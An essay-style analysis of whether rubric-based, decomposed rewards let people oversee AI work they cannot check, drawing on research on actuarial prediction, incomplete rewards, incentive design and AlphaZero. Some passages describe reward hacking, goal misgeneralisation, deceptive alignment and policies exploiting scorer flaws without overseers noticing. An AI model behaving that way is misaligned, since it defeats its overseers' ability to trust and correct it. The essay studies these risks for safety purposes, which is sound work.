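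Burgess also compared his sums with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When his method predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, against 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, against 30% and 51%. The margins were modest, but the method needed no psychiatric training and gave a prediction for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

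Later research has mostly supported this. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. According to Recht, the experts were substantially better in fewer than 6% of the 136 comparisons.

Meehl's formulas usually had weights fitted to past outcomes. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that even crudely chosen weights do well. In five studies, he compared human judges with two kinds of formula. One was a weighted sum fitted to the judges' own verdicts. The other put all the cues on the same scale and added them with equal weights. The figures are correlations with the true answers, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

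| Judges and task | Judges | Formula fitted to the judges | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical psychologists: neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students: other students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Oregon students: the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Admissions committee: later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Laboratory subjects: values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

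Equal weights beat the judges every time, though the committee's 0.19 is uncertain because it covers only 23 of the 111 students. In the last study, the experimenters calculated the true values by multiplying pairs of features, but simply adding the features still came very close.

The formula fitted to the judges is the closest to Go and colleagues' method, which also fits a weighted sum to people's overall verdicts. It did better than the judges in all five studies. This may be because it captures their expertise and leaves out their inconsistency. To test this, Dawes and a colleague tried 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against. On average these did about as well as the fitted formulas, so the judges' particular weights seem to have contributed little.

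Weights matter so little because different sums of the same cues tend to agree. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. This may help explain why Gunjal and colleagues lost nothing when they removed the importance labels from their rubrics. But a weight with the wrong sign does matter, such as the negative weight on readability that Go and colleagues got with one of their scorers.

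Dawes thinks people, and experts especially, are good at knowing what to look for and at recording it, but bad at combining it into an overall judgment. His best illustration is a study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors recorded various features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. Their ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula that combined the features they had recorded did predict survival.

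This precedent supports the argument about as well as any could. The doctors had the relevant information, but their holistic judgements didn't reflect it. A panel assessing the treatment plan might well make the same mistake, and would do better to score the plan on each of the five criteria and add up the scores.

### Why the precedent reaches only so far

Einhorn could tell that the overall ratings were useless because he knew when the patients had died. All five of Dawes's comparisons also had an outcome to check against, such as a student's grades.

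Recht shows how much depends on this. Take everyone with the same recorded data, x, and let q be the share of them who go on to break parole. A forecaster has to give them all the same probability, p. The penalty for each person is (p − y)², where y is 1 if that person breaks parole and 0 if not. The average penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q. If 30 out of 100 similar men break parole, the best prediction for each of them is 0.3. So if people judge forecasters by their average score, and the future resembles the past, a formula that tracks past rates is very hard to beat. Recht concludes that statistical rules are more accurate than expert intuition "almost by definition".

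Nobody has a value of q for the treatment plan, because no earlier patients received anything like it. To fit the weights to results, the doctors would first have to give patients plans that nobody could assess. For some tasks even collecting results would not help, because they might take decades to appear or be as hard to judge as the plan.

Go and colleagues use people's choices between whole answers as a substitute for outcomes. Those choices are a reasonable guide to quality for a question about Java, but premise 1 is that such judgements are unreliable for superhuman work. A fitted formula can average out the judges' random errors, but it will reproduce a mistaken belief that every doctor shares. Equal weights avoid this problem. Without outcomes, though, nobody can confirm that the total measures quality.

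Dawes thought a formula could be used even when the outcome can't be measured. For example, a university might want to admit students who will flourish over a whole career, but nobody can define that precisely, and it can't be measured for decades. Dawes argued that the university should still add up test scores, grades and references, because students who do better on these will probably flourish more, and the only alternative is unaided intuition.

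His main example is the choice of a bullet for the Denver police. In 1974 the police wanted a hollow-point bullet, which would be more likely to stop someone from firing back, but opponents said it would cause terrible injuries. Both sides argued about particular bullets, and officials and ballistics experts ended up doing each other's jobs, judging ballistics and making social policy respectively. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, separated these jobs. The policymakers chose three criteria (stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders), and the ballistics experts rated each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it.

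Rubric rewards require almost exactly this arrangement, in which laypeople choose the criteria and someone better qualified does the scoring. It worked without any record of later shootings. Dawes also scorned critics who insisted that formulas would fail with other judges or more important outcomes, because in 25 years those critics had not produced an example.

His reply works well against vague doubts, but there are specific reasons to think superhuman work is different. In Denver, and in the studies Dawes describes, people could judge the cues themselves. Ballistics experts could rate a bullet, and doctors could read a biopsy. The formula only added up the scores. The evidence therefore supports premise 4 and gives some support to premise 2, but it depends on premise 3 without testing it. If someone can't tell whether the treatment plan will benefit the patient, a better way of adding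 that score to four others won't help.

The bullets also stayed the same while the experts rated them, whereas training changes a policy's outputs to get higher ratings. Even the equally weighted predictions of students' grades had a correlation of only 0.60 with the actual grades, which accounts for 36% of the variation. That is useful for choosing among applicants, but a weak student or a poor output could still easily get high scores.

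Finally, Meehl's results concern averages. He imagined Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A formula based only on his habits will predict that he goes, while anyone who sees his cast will predict that he stays home. Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice such things, but he wanted to judge the experts by their success rate too. That may be reasonable for parole boards, but the overseer of a medical model may care more about the one plan in a thousand that would kill someone than about the average quality of the rest. Meehl also restricted his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and, according to Recht, thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended ones.

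Premise 5 rests on arguments about design, and none of this research bears on it directly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, claims that explicit criteria systematically narrow the loopholes a policy can exploit in training. The compositional model also has few adjustable weights, which is a good reason to expect fewer flaws in the aggregation rule. But the language model that does the scoring still has as many parameters as before, and a policy can exploit its mistakes too.

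### What other oversight methods split up

AI safety researchers proposed breaking up hard evaluations well before rubric rewards became common. Those older proposals are easy to confuse with this one, but they differ in what they split up.

Iterated amplification splits a hard question among many assistants. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of part of a 2023 course on AI safety, gives the example of someone who has to answer a research question in theoretical physics without knowing any. He gets 100 assistants, who each spend 15 minutes on the problem and report back, and each assistant might have 100 more. A model then learns to produce directly what a person and assistants can produce together, and it serves as a better assistant in the next round. The method assumes that many small contributions from people who cannot see the whole problem will add up to a solution. The summary treats this as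 an open question, and its example from chess is discouraging. In 1999 Garry Kasparov beat a large group of amateurs who were playing together with help from strong players.

Recursive reward modelling splits up the work of evaluation. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a hierarchy of reward models in which higher models supervise lower ones, with human judgement as the ultimate foundation. In a related OpenAI experiment, a model summarised short passages of a book, then summarised the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People judging the final summary could read the chapter summaries instead of the book. Most of the results were good, but the method can miss the overall plot. *AGISF Week 4* suggests this may be a general weakness of splitting up tasks.

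In debate, two models argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments without having to work through the underlying problem. Step-by-step supervision, also called process supervision, gives a separate reward for each step in a chain of reasoning.

A decomposed reward splits the verdict. The differences are clearer with the treatment plan:

| Method | What it splits | What someone has to judge |
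|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | The question | Answers to smaller questions, such as how one drug affects the kidneys |
| Recursive reward modelling | The work of evaluating | The plan, with help from models trained to evaluate parts of the problem |
| Debate | The arguments | One model's defence of the plan and another's attack on it |
| Step-by-step supervision | The working | Each step of the reasoning that led to the plan |
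| Decomposed reward | The verdict | The whole plan, on one criterion at a time |

The last row shows a weakness in relying on "simpler questions", which is that asking something narrower than "is this a good plan?" doesn't make the plan any shorter or less complicated. A scorer who wants to know whether the drugs interact dangerously can ignore the prose style and the cost, but still has to consider all nine drugs and every change in the schedule.

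Go and colleagues call their method a simple instance of divide and conquer, a strategy that keeps breaking a problem down until every piece is easy. Their version splits the problem only once, but they note that it could in principle keep splitting, down to individual factual claims. It would then look more like amplification, and would depend more on whether different scorers' isolated judgments of small pieces combine into a sound judgment of the whole.

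Syed and colleagues think it is too early to rank debate, recursive reward modelling and step-by-step supervision for agents in real use. The evidence for debate is mostly theoretical, and a judge may believe a fluent but incorrect argument. Step-by-step supervision has worked well in mathematics, where each step is right or wrong, but open-ended work often lacks such steps. Rubric rewards have a practical advantage, since researchers already use them widely in healthcare and scientific reasoning. The methods can also be combined. For example, two models could debate the treatment plan's expected benefit while a program checks the doses.

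### Three senses of "oversee"

Overseeing a model can mean at least three things: reading what the model is rewarded for, judging a particular output, or knowing what the policy has learned to pursue. A decomposed reward helps a great deal with the first, somewhat with the second, and hardly at all with the third.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a rubric reward as "decomposed and auditable rather than a scalar to be trusted". This is fair as far as reading the reward goes. A doctor who reads the five criteria can notice, before any training begins, that none of them mentions the patient's own wishes. She could not do that with an ordinary preference model. The criteria are also just as easy to read when the policy is superhuman, because they are still a short list in plain English.

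Judging an output depends on the scores as well as the list of criteria. When the doctor sees a score of 0.9 for expected benefit, she learns what the scorer concluded. If she can check that conclusion, the breakdown shows her where to look. Otherwise she must take the score on trust, though it covers only one aspect of the plan.

The reward can't show what the policy has learned to pursue, because a scorer sees only the policy's outputs. Suppose that in every training case the best treatment also had the most published trials. One policy might learn to look for whatever will help the patient, and another for whatever has the most trials. Both would write the same plans and receive the same five scores, so training would not favour either. Their plans would differ only later, for a patient whose best option is a new drug that few researchers have studied. Neither reading the criteria nor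 scoring the plans with perfect accuracy would have distinguished the two policies before then.

In goal misgeneralisation, a policy does what its designers intended in training but pursues a different objective once it is in use. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends spam because it has learned to maximise the number of replies to its emails. They also mention deceptive alignment, in which a model would behave well in training while concealing other aims, but consider it largely theoretical at present levels of capability. Go and colleagues themselves warn that language models might be able to find and exploit flaws in their evaluation procedures without their overseers noticing.

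The problem affects other kinds of reward too. Syed and colleagues note that the success of step-by-step supervision in mathematics does not show that it would catch an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long series of actions. With a readable reward, researchers at least know exactly what training encouraged, which helps them guess what the policy may have learned instead. To test those guesses, they have to examine the policy's internal workings or try the policy on cases where the possible objectives lead to different behaviour. Syed and colleagues say researchers are still far from fully understanding the internal workings of agents that carry out long tasks. In the medical example, trying the policy on such cases means finding patients for whom researchers know the best-studied treatment is wrong.

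## Can a list of criteria cover everything that matters?

A policy could learn to pursue exactly what its criteria describe and still write bad treatment plans if the people who wrote the criteria forgot something important, such as the patient's exhaustion in the medical example. Premise 2 therefore depends on coverage, or how much of what matters about an output the criteria capture.

No list captures everything that matters, so the argument holds only if incomplete lists are good enough. Training a policy hard on a list that covers nine tenths of what people care about can deliver much less than nine tenths of the benefit, and the result can even be worse than not training at all.

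### What happens to whatever the list omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved this for a simple model of a person who gives instructions to a robot. The person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility rises whenever any one of them rises. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The person can include only some of the attributes in the robot's reward. The robot then gradually changes the world until the reward is as high as the limits allow.

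If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to improve a listed one and get a higher reward, so the state would not be final. This holds whatever optimisation algorithm the robot uses.

A small example shows how the damage develops. Suppose people value three things, a, b and c, which share a budget of 12 units. The true value is √a + √b + √c, so the first unit of anything is worth more than the tenth. The best split is four units of each, which is worth 6. Now suppose the reward omits c, leaving √a + √b, and the starting split has plenty of c. The last column shows the true value with logarithms (ln a + ln b + ln c) instead of square roots.

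| a, b, c | Reward | True value, roots | True value, logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.00 | 5.16 | 2.30 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 | 3.91 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 4.86 | 5.31 | 1.94 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 | falls without limit |

The incomplete reward works well at first because people start with more c than they need. After (4, 4, 4), the reward keeps rising while the true value falls, and people end up worse off than when they started. The scores for a and b are perfectly accurate, unlike the proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so better scoring would not help.

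With square roots, losing all of c reduces value by about a fifth from the best possible. With logarithms, value can fall without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious damage.

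So the number of missing criteria matters less than how much harm results when one of them reaches its minimum. Omitting "is it concise?" from a list for questions about Java will produce some tiresome answers, while a list for treatment plans that omits kidney damage could kill someone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content. The designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can total at most 100, so the highest total utility is 20, with 5 of each. If the designers reward only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulations, utility eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers rewarded. Revenue is the easiest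 of the four to measure, and community well-being is the hardest. Real lists of criteria are also likely to omit things that are hard to measure or put into words.

The theorem's assumptions do not fully match how language models are trained. It describes optimisation that continues indefinitely, whereas researchers eventually stop training. It also assumes that attributes compete, but a mediocre answer can often become both clearer and more accurate. Where criteria overlap, as Go and colleagues' did, training on the listed ones may also improve some unlisted ones, though *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the opposite for medical answers.

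A catch-all criterion, such as "is this plan good for the patient overall?", would make the list complete, but scoring it requires the holistic judgement that people cannot make reliably under premise 1. Broader criteria leave fewer gaps but are harder to score, while a list of narrow criteria can always miss something that matters.

Careful drafting is also unlikely to solve the problem. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare rewards with commercial contracts, which never cover every situation, and argue that misspecified rewards are a fundamental problem and not just the result of poor engineering. Contracts work anyway because people rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge. A builder knows not to knock down the neighbours' fence even if his contract doesn't mention it. They conclude that AI systems will need a similar ability to recognise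 which actions a community regards as wrong and count that against taking them. That might well make incomplete lists safer, but overseers would then rely on the model's grasp of unwritten rules, which they can't inspect the way they inspect a rubric.

A list can also fail because of what it includes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a theoretical paper from 2025, considers an agent that can get a large reward, M, by reaching its true goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state that gives no reward. The flawed reward adds M/20 for each moment the agent spends at a stepping stone towards the goal. If a full cycle takes 100 moments, pursuing the goal yields an average of about M/100 per moment, so the agent does better by staying on the stepping stone forever. Rubrics contain many stepping stones, such as "shows the calculation". Rewarding them is probably harmless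 in a single answer, but an agent on a long research project might keep collecting evidence and never finish.

### Paying for part of a job

Economists had already studied this problem in human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone when only part of the work can be measured. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Some teachers might even cheat, as one in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989 when she gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

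Their starkest result concerns a homeowner and a building contractor. The contractor divides his time between things the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on schedule, and things she can't, such as attention to detail. The job is worthless to her if he spends no time on the things she can't measure. He will work a certain number of hours without a bonus, and an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on another.

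With a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how he divides those hours, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. If she offers even a small bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality earns him more than an hour spent on detail, so he spends all his time on punctuality and the job is worth nothing. Her best policy is to offer no bonus, even though she cares about punctuality and can measure it.

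In less extreme cases the right bonus depends on what the measured work displaces. For a teacher who is indifferent to financial risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to

bonus = B1 − B2 × d

B1 and B2 are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is how much unmeasured effort each unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose an extra hour of drilling is worth 10, an extra hour of open-ended teaching is worth 16, and each hour of drilling displaces half an hour of open-ended teaching. The bonus should be 10 − (0.5 × 16) = 2. If each hour of drilling displaces a whole hour, the formula gives 10 − 16 = −6, so the school should discourage drilling even though drilling is useful. But if drilling makes open-ended teaching easier, d is negative and the bonus should be more than 10.

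The same reasoning applies to the weights in a rubric. A doctor might reasonably give citing studies a weight of 0.7 based on how important citations are, but the best weight for training also depends on what the policy gets worse at as it learns to cite more studies.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest several remedies besides weaker incentives. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. She can also restrict what workers may do instead of paying them for doing the right thing. Research on electronics firms fits their theory. When performance was hard to measure, the firms tended to employ their own salespeople instead of using independent agents.

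Developers could copy some of this, for example by training one model intensively to calculate doses and leaving the rest of the plan to another. Fixed wages are harder to copy. The contractor takes care over details without a bonus because he doesn't mind working, up to a point. A policy does unrewarded things well only if its earlier training taught it to, and further training can undo that. Training only lightly on the list would preserve more of those habits but sacrifice some of the improvement that makes a superhuman model worth having.

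### Limiting change and updating the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the robot keep every unlisted attribute at its current level. Nothing outside the list can then get worse, so any gain in the reward is a real gain.

This form of safety can prevent improvements. In the example with three attributes, starting from (1, 1, 10), the robot would have to leave c at 10. The other two units are already split between a and b in the best possible way, so nothing would improve. People would miss the rise in true value from 5.16 to 6, which came from using up surplus c. The overseer also needs a way to tell the robot what counts as a change without listing the attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult. It would be especially awkward in medicine, where the purpose of treatment is to change the patient.

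The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the reward, replace it or switch the robot off. By itself this guarantees very little, because a robot might destroy a huge amount of something unlisted for a tiny gain in something listed. The only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices unlisted things only as far as this helps with listed ones.

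The person can then make steady progress by listing whichever attributes currently add the most utility for the resources they use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this quantity an attribute's sensitivity. In the square-root example, the sensitivity of a is 1/(2√a), and likewise for b and c:

| a, b, c | Sensitivity of a and b | Sensitivity of c | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 0.50 | 0.16 | Reward a and b |
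| 4, 4, 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Stop |
| 5, 5, 2 | 0.22 | 0.35 | Put c on the list |

This works if the robot changes the world slowly enough for her reviews to keep up and doesn't interfere with her ability to change the reward. In theory, combining the two remedies would lead to the best possible state.

However, the overseer has to know how much c is left and how valuable more of it would be, even while c isn't on the list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit how many attributes she can put into the reward, but not how many she knows about. That fits a company that knows community well-being matters and can survey its users now and then, but not an overseer who has never heard of c.

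### Qualities that have no name yet

A model that is better than people at a task might succeed partly by using features of the problem that people have no words for. Chess is a good place to look for such features because programs play far better than any human, and the right answer is much easier to check than in science or medicine.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for them in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the network's internal activity along the chosen line with its activity along inferior lines from the same position. Writing z for the activity and v for a list of weights, they searched for the simplest v such that

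v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(inferior line)

at every step. Each such v is a candidate concept, a quantity that is consistently higher when AlphaZero's plan is going well. (They reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something.) To find difficult ideas, they used positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

The researchers then discarded most of the candidate concepts. They used example positions to try to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, then tested it on new positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. They also compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, and kept only concepts that could be reproduced more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

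Finally, they tested whether four leading grandmasters could learn the remaining concepts. Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
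| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player had 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so these percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. All four improved, which is impressive given how much chess they had already studied. But the sample is tiny, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

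One grandmaster went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4 on the concept of improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one position, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that seems harmless. The advance weakens the opponent's king just enough to justify giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later. Another concept is playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move on one of these puzzles before the lesson but missed it on another afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people put more emphasis on getting the king to safety than AlphaZero does.

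The study supports the objection up to a point. Grandmasters writing a rubric for chess moves would surely include material and king safety, and their rubric would give low scores to some of AlphaZero's best ideas. But Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combine known ideas in ways that break the usual rules, and they linked the two concepts above to existing ones such as space and king safety. The grandmasters might therefore have listed roughly the right criteria but misjudged when to make exceptions to them.

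The study also shows that people can learn some of what a superhuman model has discovered. They could then add it to their list of criteria, but finding missing criteria this way is much harder without a clear measure of success like winning the game. The teachability filter may also make the results look too hopeful, because the grandmasters never saw the concepts that another network had failed to learn.

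AlphaZero's chess concepts are means to winning, so people could reward it for winning without naming concepts such as "provoke the pawn, then sacrifice the queen". If people can state and measure what they ultimately want, a model can discover unnamed means by itself. Unnamed harms are harder to handle. For example, nine interacting drugs might have a slow harmful effect that medicine has not yet described, and a reward for recovery within a year would not discourage a model from prescribing them together.

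### Rewards from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want to reward ends in this way. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an action without seeing its consequences. They argue that this usually imposes "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that its human raters fail to appreciate.

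"Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes a hypothetical agent trained on human thought from different periods. An agent trained on the thought of five thousand years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thought of three hundred years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. Progress beyond each way of thinking required testing it against the world. A scorer that applies human criteria to a text is similarly limited to the thinking behind those criteria if it receives no information about what happened next.

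Silver and Sutton's claim is a little too strong when people can recognise a good idea that they would not have had. The grandmasters often missed AlphaZero's moves but called them clever after seeing the analysis. With enough explanation, then, the ceiling can be higher than what the raters would produce themselves. There is still a ceiling, though, and it might have been much lower if a scorer had marked the same moves without the analysis.

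Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which come from measurements of what an action does. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor's reward could be exam results. Human reports can also count if they describe an action's consequences. For example, a report from someone who ate a cake is better evidence of whether it was tasty than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

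People would still decide what to aim for. A user might say "improve my fitness", and a neural network would choose relevant measurements and combine them into a reward. The user's later feedback on how satisfied they were would help correct that choice. Silver and Sutton describe this as two levels of optimisation, with user feedback at the top and measured signals below, so that a small amount of human judgement can guide a lot of learning.

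This improves the scores much more than their coverage of what matters. Heart rate, sleep and steps are three criteria, and an assistant trained hard on them might neglect the user's friendships or sore knees. Exam results are an especially poor example, since Holmstrom and Milgrom used test scores to illustrate how people neglect what nobody measures. User satisfaction may reflect some omissions, but only those that users notice and connect with the assistant's advice. If a neural network chooses the measurements without reporting its choices, people lose some of the readability that made named criteria attractive.

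Grounded rewards also take time. Silver and Sutton note that even a drug designed with AI needs trials, which can't be finished overnight. Much of their evidence comes from games and formal mathematics, where feedback is fast and exact. AlphaProof, for example, started with about a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more using a proof-checking program. They admit that earlier agents of this kind did not move on to open-ended problems with ill-defined rewards, but they think this will soon be possible.

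*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey sympathetic to moving beyond human supervision, ranks training methods on five levels. These range from human judgement of every output to a loop in which the policy, its rewards and its tasks all develop together. Even at the highest level, human objectives may remain. The survey also warns that policies and their evaluators might adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard stops improving.

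### Caps on ability and failures of safety

Silver and Sutton worry mainly that human judgement will hold agents back, while Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worry that an agent will destroy things nobody thought to protect. An incomplete list of criteria can cause either problem without the other.

A chess rubric that always penalises giving up the queen would produce a weaker player but hurt nobody. An agent rewarded only for reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, one of Silver and Sutton's examples, would not be limited in this way, since it could use methods that no human would have considered. But it could be dangerous, because its reward does not count what those methods do to people. A list of criteria for treatment plans might cause both problems if it penalised any unusual combination of drugs and left out patients' exhaustion. Some omissions do little harm of either kind, because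 the missing quality improves along with the listed ones or never matters much.

This distinction complicates the case for human-chosen criteria. A cap sometimes protects people. A doctor who marks down every treatment she doesn't understand will reject some brilliant plans, but also some that would have caused harm she couldn't have predicted. Rewarding only measured results would stop her from rejecting either kind. Silver and Sutton concede that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted on their own for long periods, and that AI systems could become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking. They reply that people could gradually correct a bad reward as signs of concern appear, before it does too much damage. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, this requires someone to notice the damage in time.

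Caps are less dangerous but may be harder to detect. An exhausted patient can complain, and the doctors can then add exhaustion to their list, but nobody will complain about missing a better treatment that the policy never proposed because it would have scored poorly on the criteria.

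## Can the criteria be scored on work people cannot check?

A complete list of criteria is useless unless a person or a model can score work correctly on each one. Premise 3 is that they can, even for superhuman work such as a treatment plan that no clinician understands. How hard this is depends on the criterion.

### What a scorer needs to know

A person who knows no medicine can score a treatment plan on surface criteria, such as whether it is readable or repeats itself. Reference criteria concern whether the text agrees with something people already trust, such as the patient's records. Scoring them takes patience and access to that source, but not the ability to write the plan. Substantive criteria concern whether a claim is true, a treatment safe or a proof valid when no trusted source settles the matter.

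| Kind of criterion | What the scorer needs | Examples from the treatment plan |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | The text | Is it readable? Is it the right length? |
| Reference | The text and a trusted source | Are the doses within published limits? Does it fit the patient's records? |
| Substantive | Much of the ability needed to do the task | Will the patient benefit? |

The same criterion can belong in different rows depending on the work being scored. "Is it factual?" is a reference criterion for an answer about the Mona Lisa but a substantive one for a claim that no scientist has tested. "Is the proof valid?" is substantive for a proof in ordinary prose, but Lean can check the proof once someone has translated it correctly. As a model's work moves beyond what people know, criteria tend to become substantive, even though their wording stays just as easy to read.

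Splitting a verdict into separate questions helps most with reference criteria. A doctor who judges a long plan as a whole may never check the fourth drug's dose, but she will if she has to answer a separate question about doses. Dangerous interactions can only partly be looked up. Nine drugs make 36 pairs, and a pharmacist can look up each pair in a database. But three drugs might be dangerous together even if every pair is safe, and researchers will have studied few of the 84 possible groups of three.

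With substantive criteria, splitting mostly just removes distractions, because the scorer still has to understand the whole plan.

Go and colleagues' list has this problem. With GPT-3.5 as the scorer, helpfulness had the largest weight, and asking whether an answer is helpful is almost the same as asking whether it is good, which is the question the method was meant to break into parts. Choosing answers by helpfulness alone also worked almost as well as using the full list. Helpfulness had a small weight with Flan-T5, but because the criteria overlap, this doesn't show that Flan-T5 avoided judging overall quality.

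This does little harm for a question about Java, since most people can tell whether the answer helps. But a treatment plan is helpful if it makes the patient better, and nobody can judge that. The doctors could drop helpfulness and keep only the criteria they can check, but the reward would then favour plans that are readable, well cited and correctly dosed, whether or not they work.

### When small checks add up

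There are conditions under which many small checks are more reliable than one large one. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, worked some of them out using interactive proofs, a part of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. Their reviewer rejects a claim as soon as it fails a check and accepts it after enough passes. Suppose a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q, and the reviewer performs each check correctly with probability at least c. The chance that a false claim passes n such checks is then at most

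(1 − c(1 − q))ⁿ

This holds however cleverly the model responds.

Their worked example is matrix multiplication. A model claims that the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B, is C. The reviewer can check this without multiplying A by B, by picking a random list v of zeros and ones and comparing A(Bv) with Cv. For tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, this takes about 30,000 multiplications instead of a million. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q = 1/2. Zhang and colleagues compared five of these checks with one full multiplication, using the same total reviewer effort. They wanted to accept a wrong answer at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time.

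| Method | Accepts a wrong answer, at most | Accepts a right answer, at least |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the small checks meet both targets, but Zhang and colleagues assumed the figures for mental effort and did not measure them in people. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it also meets both targets and does better than the small checks on true claims.

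Small checks are much less useful for finding a single flaw in a long list. Zhang and colleagues describe an organiser who checks random entries in a conference schedule against fixed records. If the schedule violates one of 100 requirements, each random check has a 1% chance of finding the problem. The organiser would need 299 random checks to reduce the chance of missing it below 5%, so checking all 100 requirements would be quicker.

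The treatment plan has a more basic problem, because nobody knows how likely an ineffective plan is to fail checks on doses, records and citations. In both examples, the reviewer knows how likely a false claim is to fail a check. Zhang and colleagues leave that probability to be set for each application, and they restrict their model to claims that are definitely true or false. An ineffective plan might pass every time, in which case q = 1, the formula gives 1 for any n, and a thousand passes are no evidence that the plan works.

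### What a readable name can hide

A score can also measure something other than what its name suggests. One example in human ratings is the halo effect, where a good overall impression raises the ratings for every separate quality. The low factuality score for "Robots" in Go and colleagues' Java example looks like the same effect. If a halo affects all five scores for the treatment plan, the doctors have a single overall judgement instead of five separate ones.

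Research on concept bottleneck models has found a subtler problem. These models first score an input on named concepts, then make a prediction from those scores alone. A model that identifies birds might score "blue wings" and "curved beak" before it names the species. The design should let people see why the model chose a species and correct any scores it got wrong.

But if developers train both stages together, the concept scores can carry extra information that helps the final prediction. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose two species both have blue wings. The first stage might learn to score one 0.91 and the other 0.93 for that concept, and the second stage could then use the difference to tell the species apart. A person would read both scores as "blue wings" and miss what decided the result.

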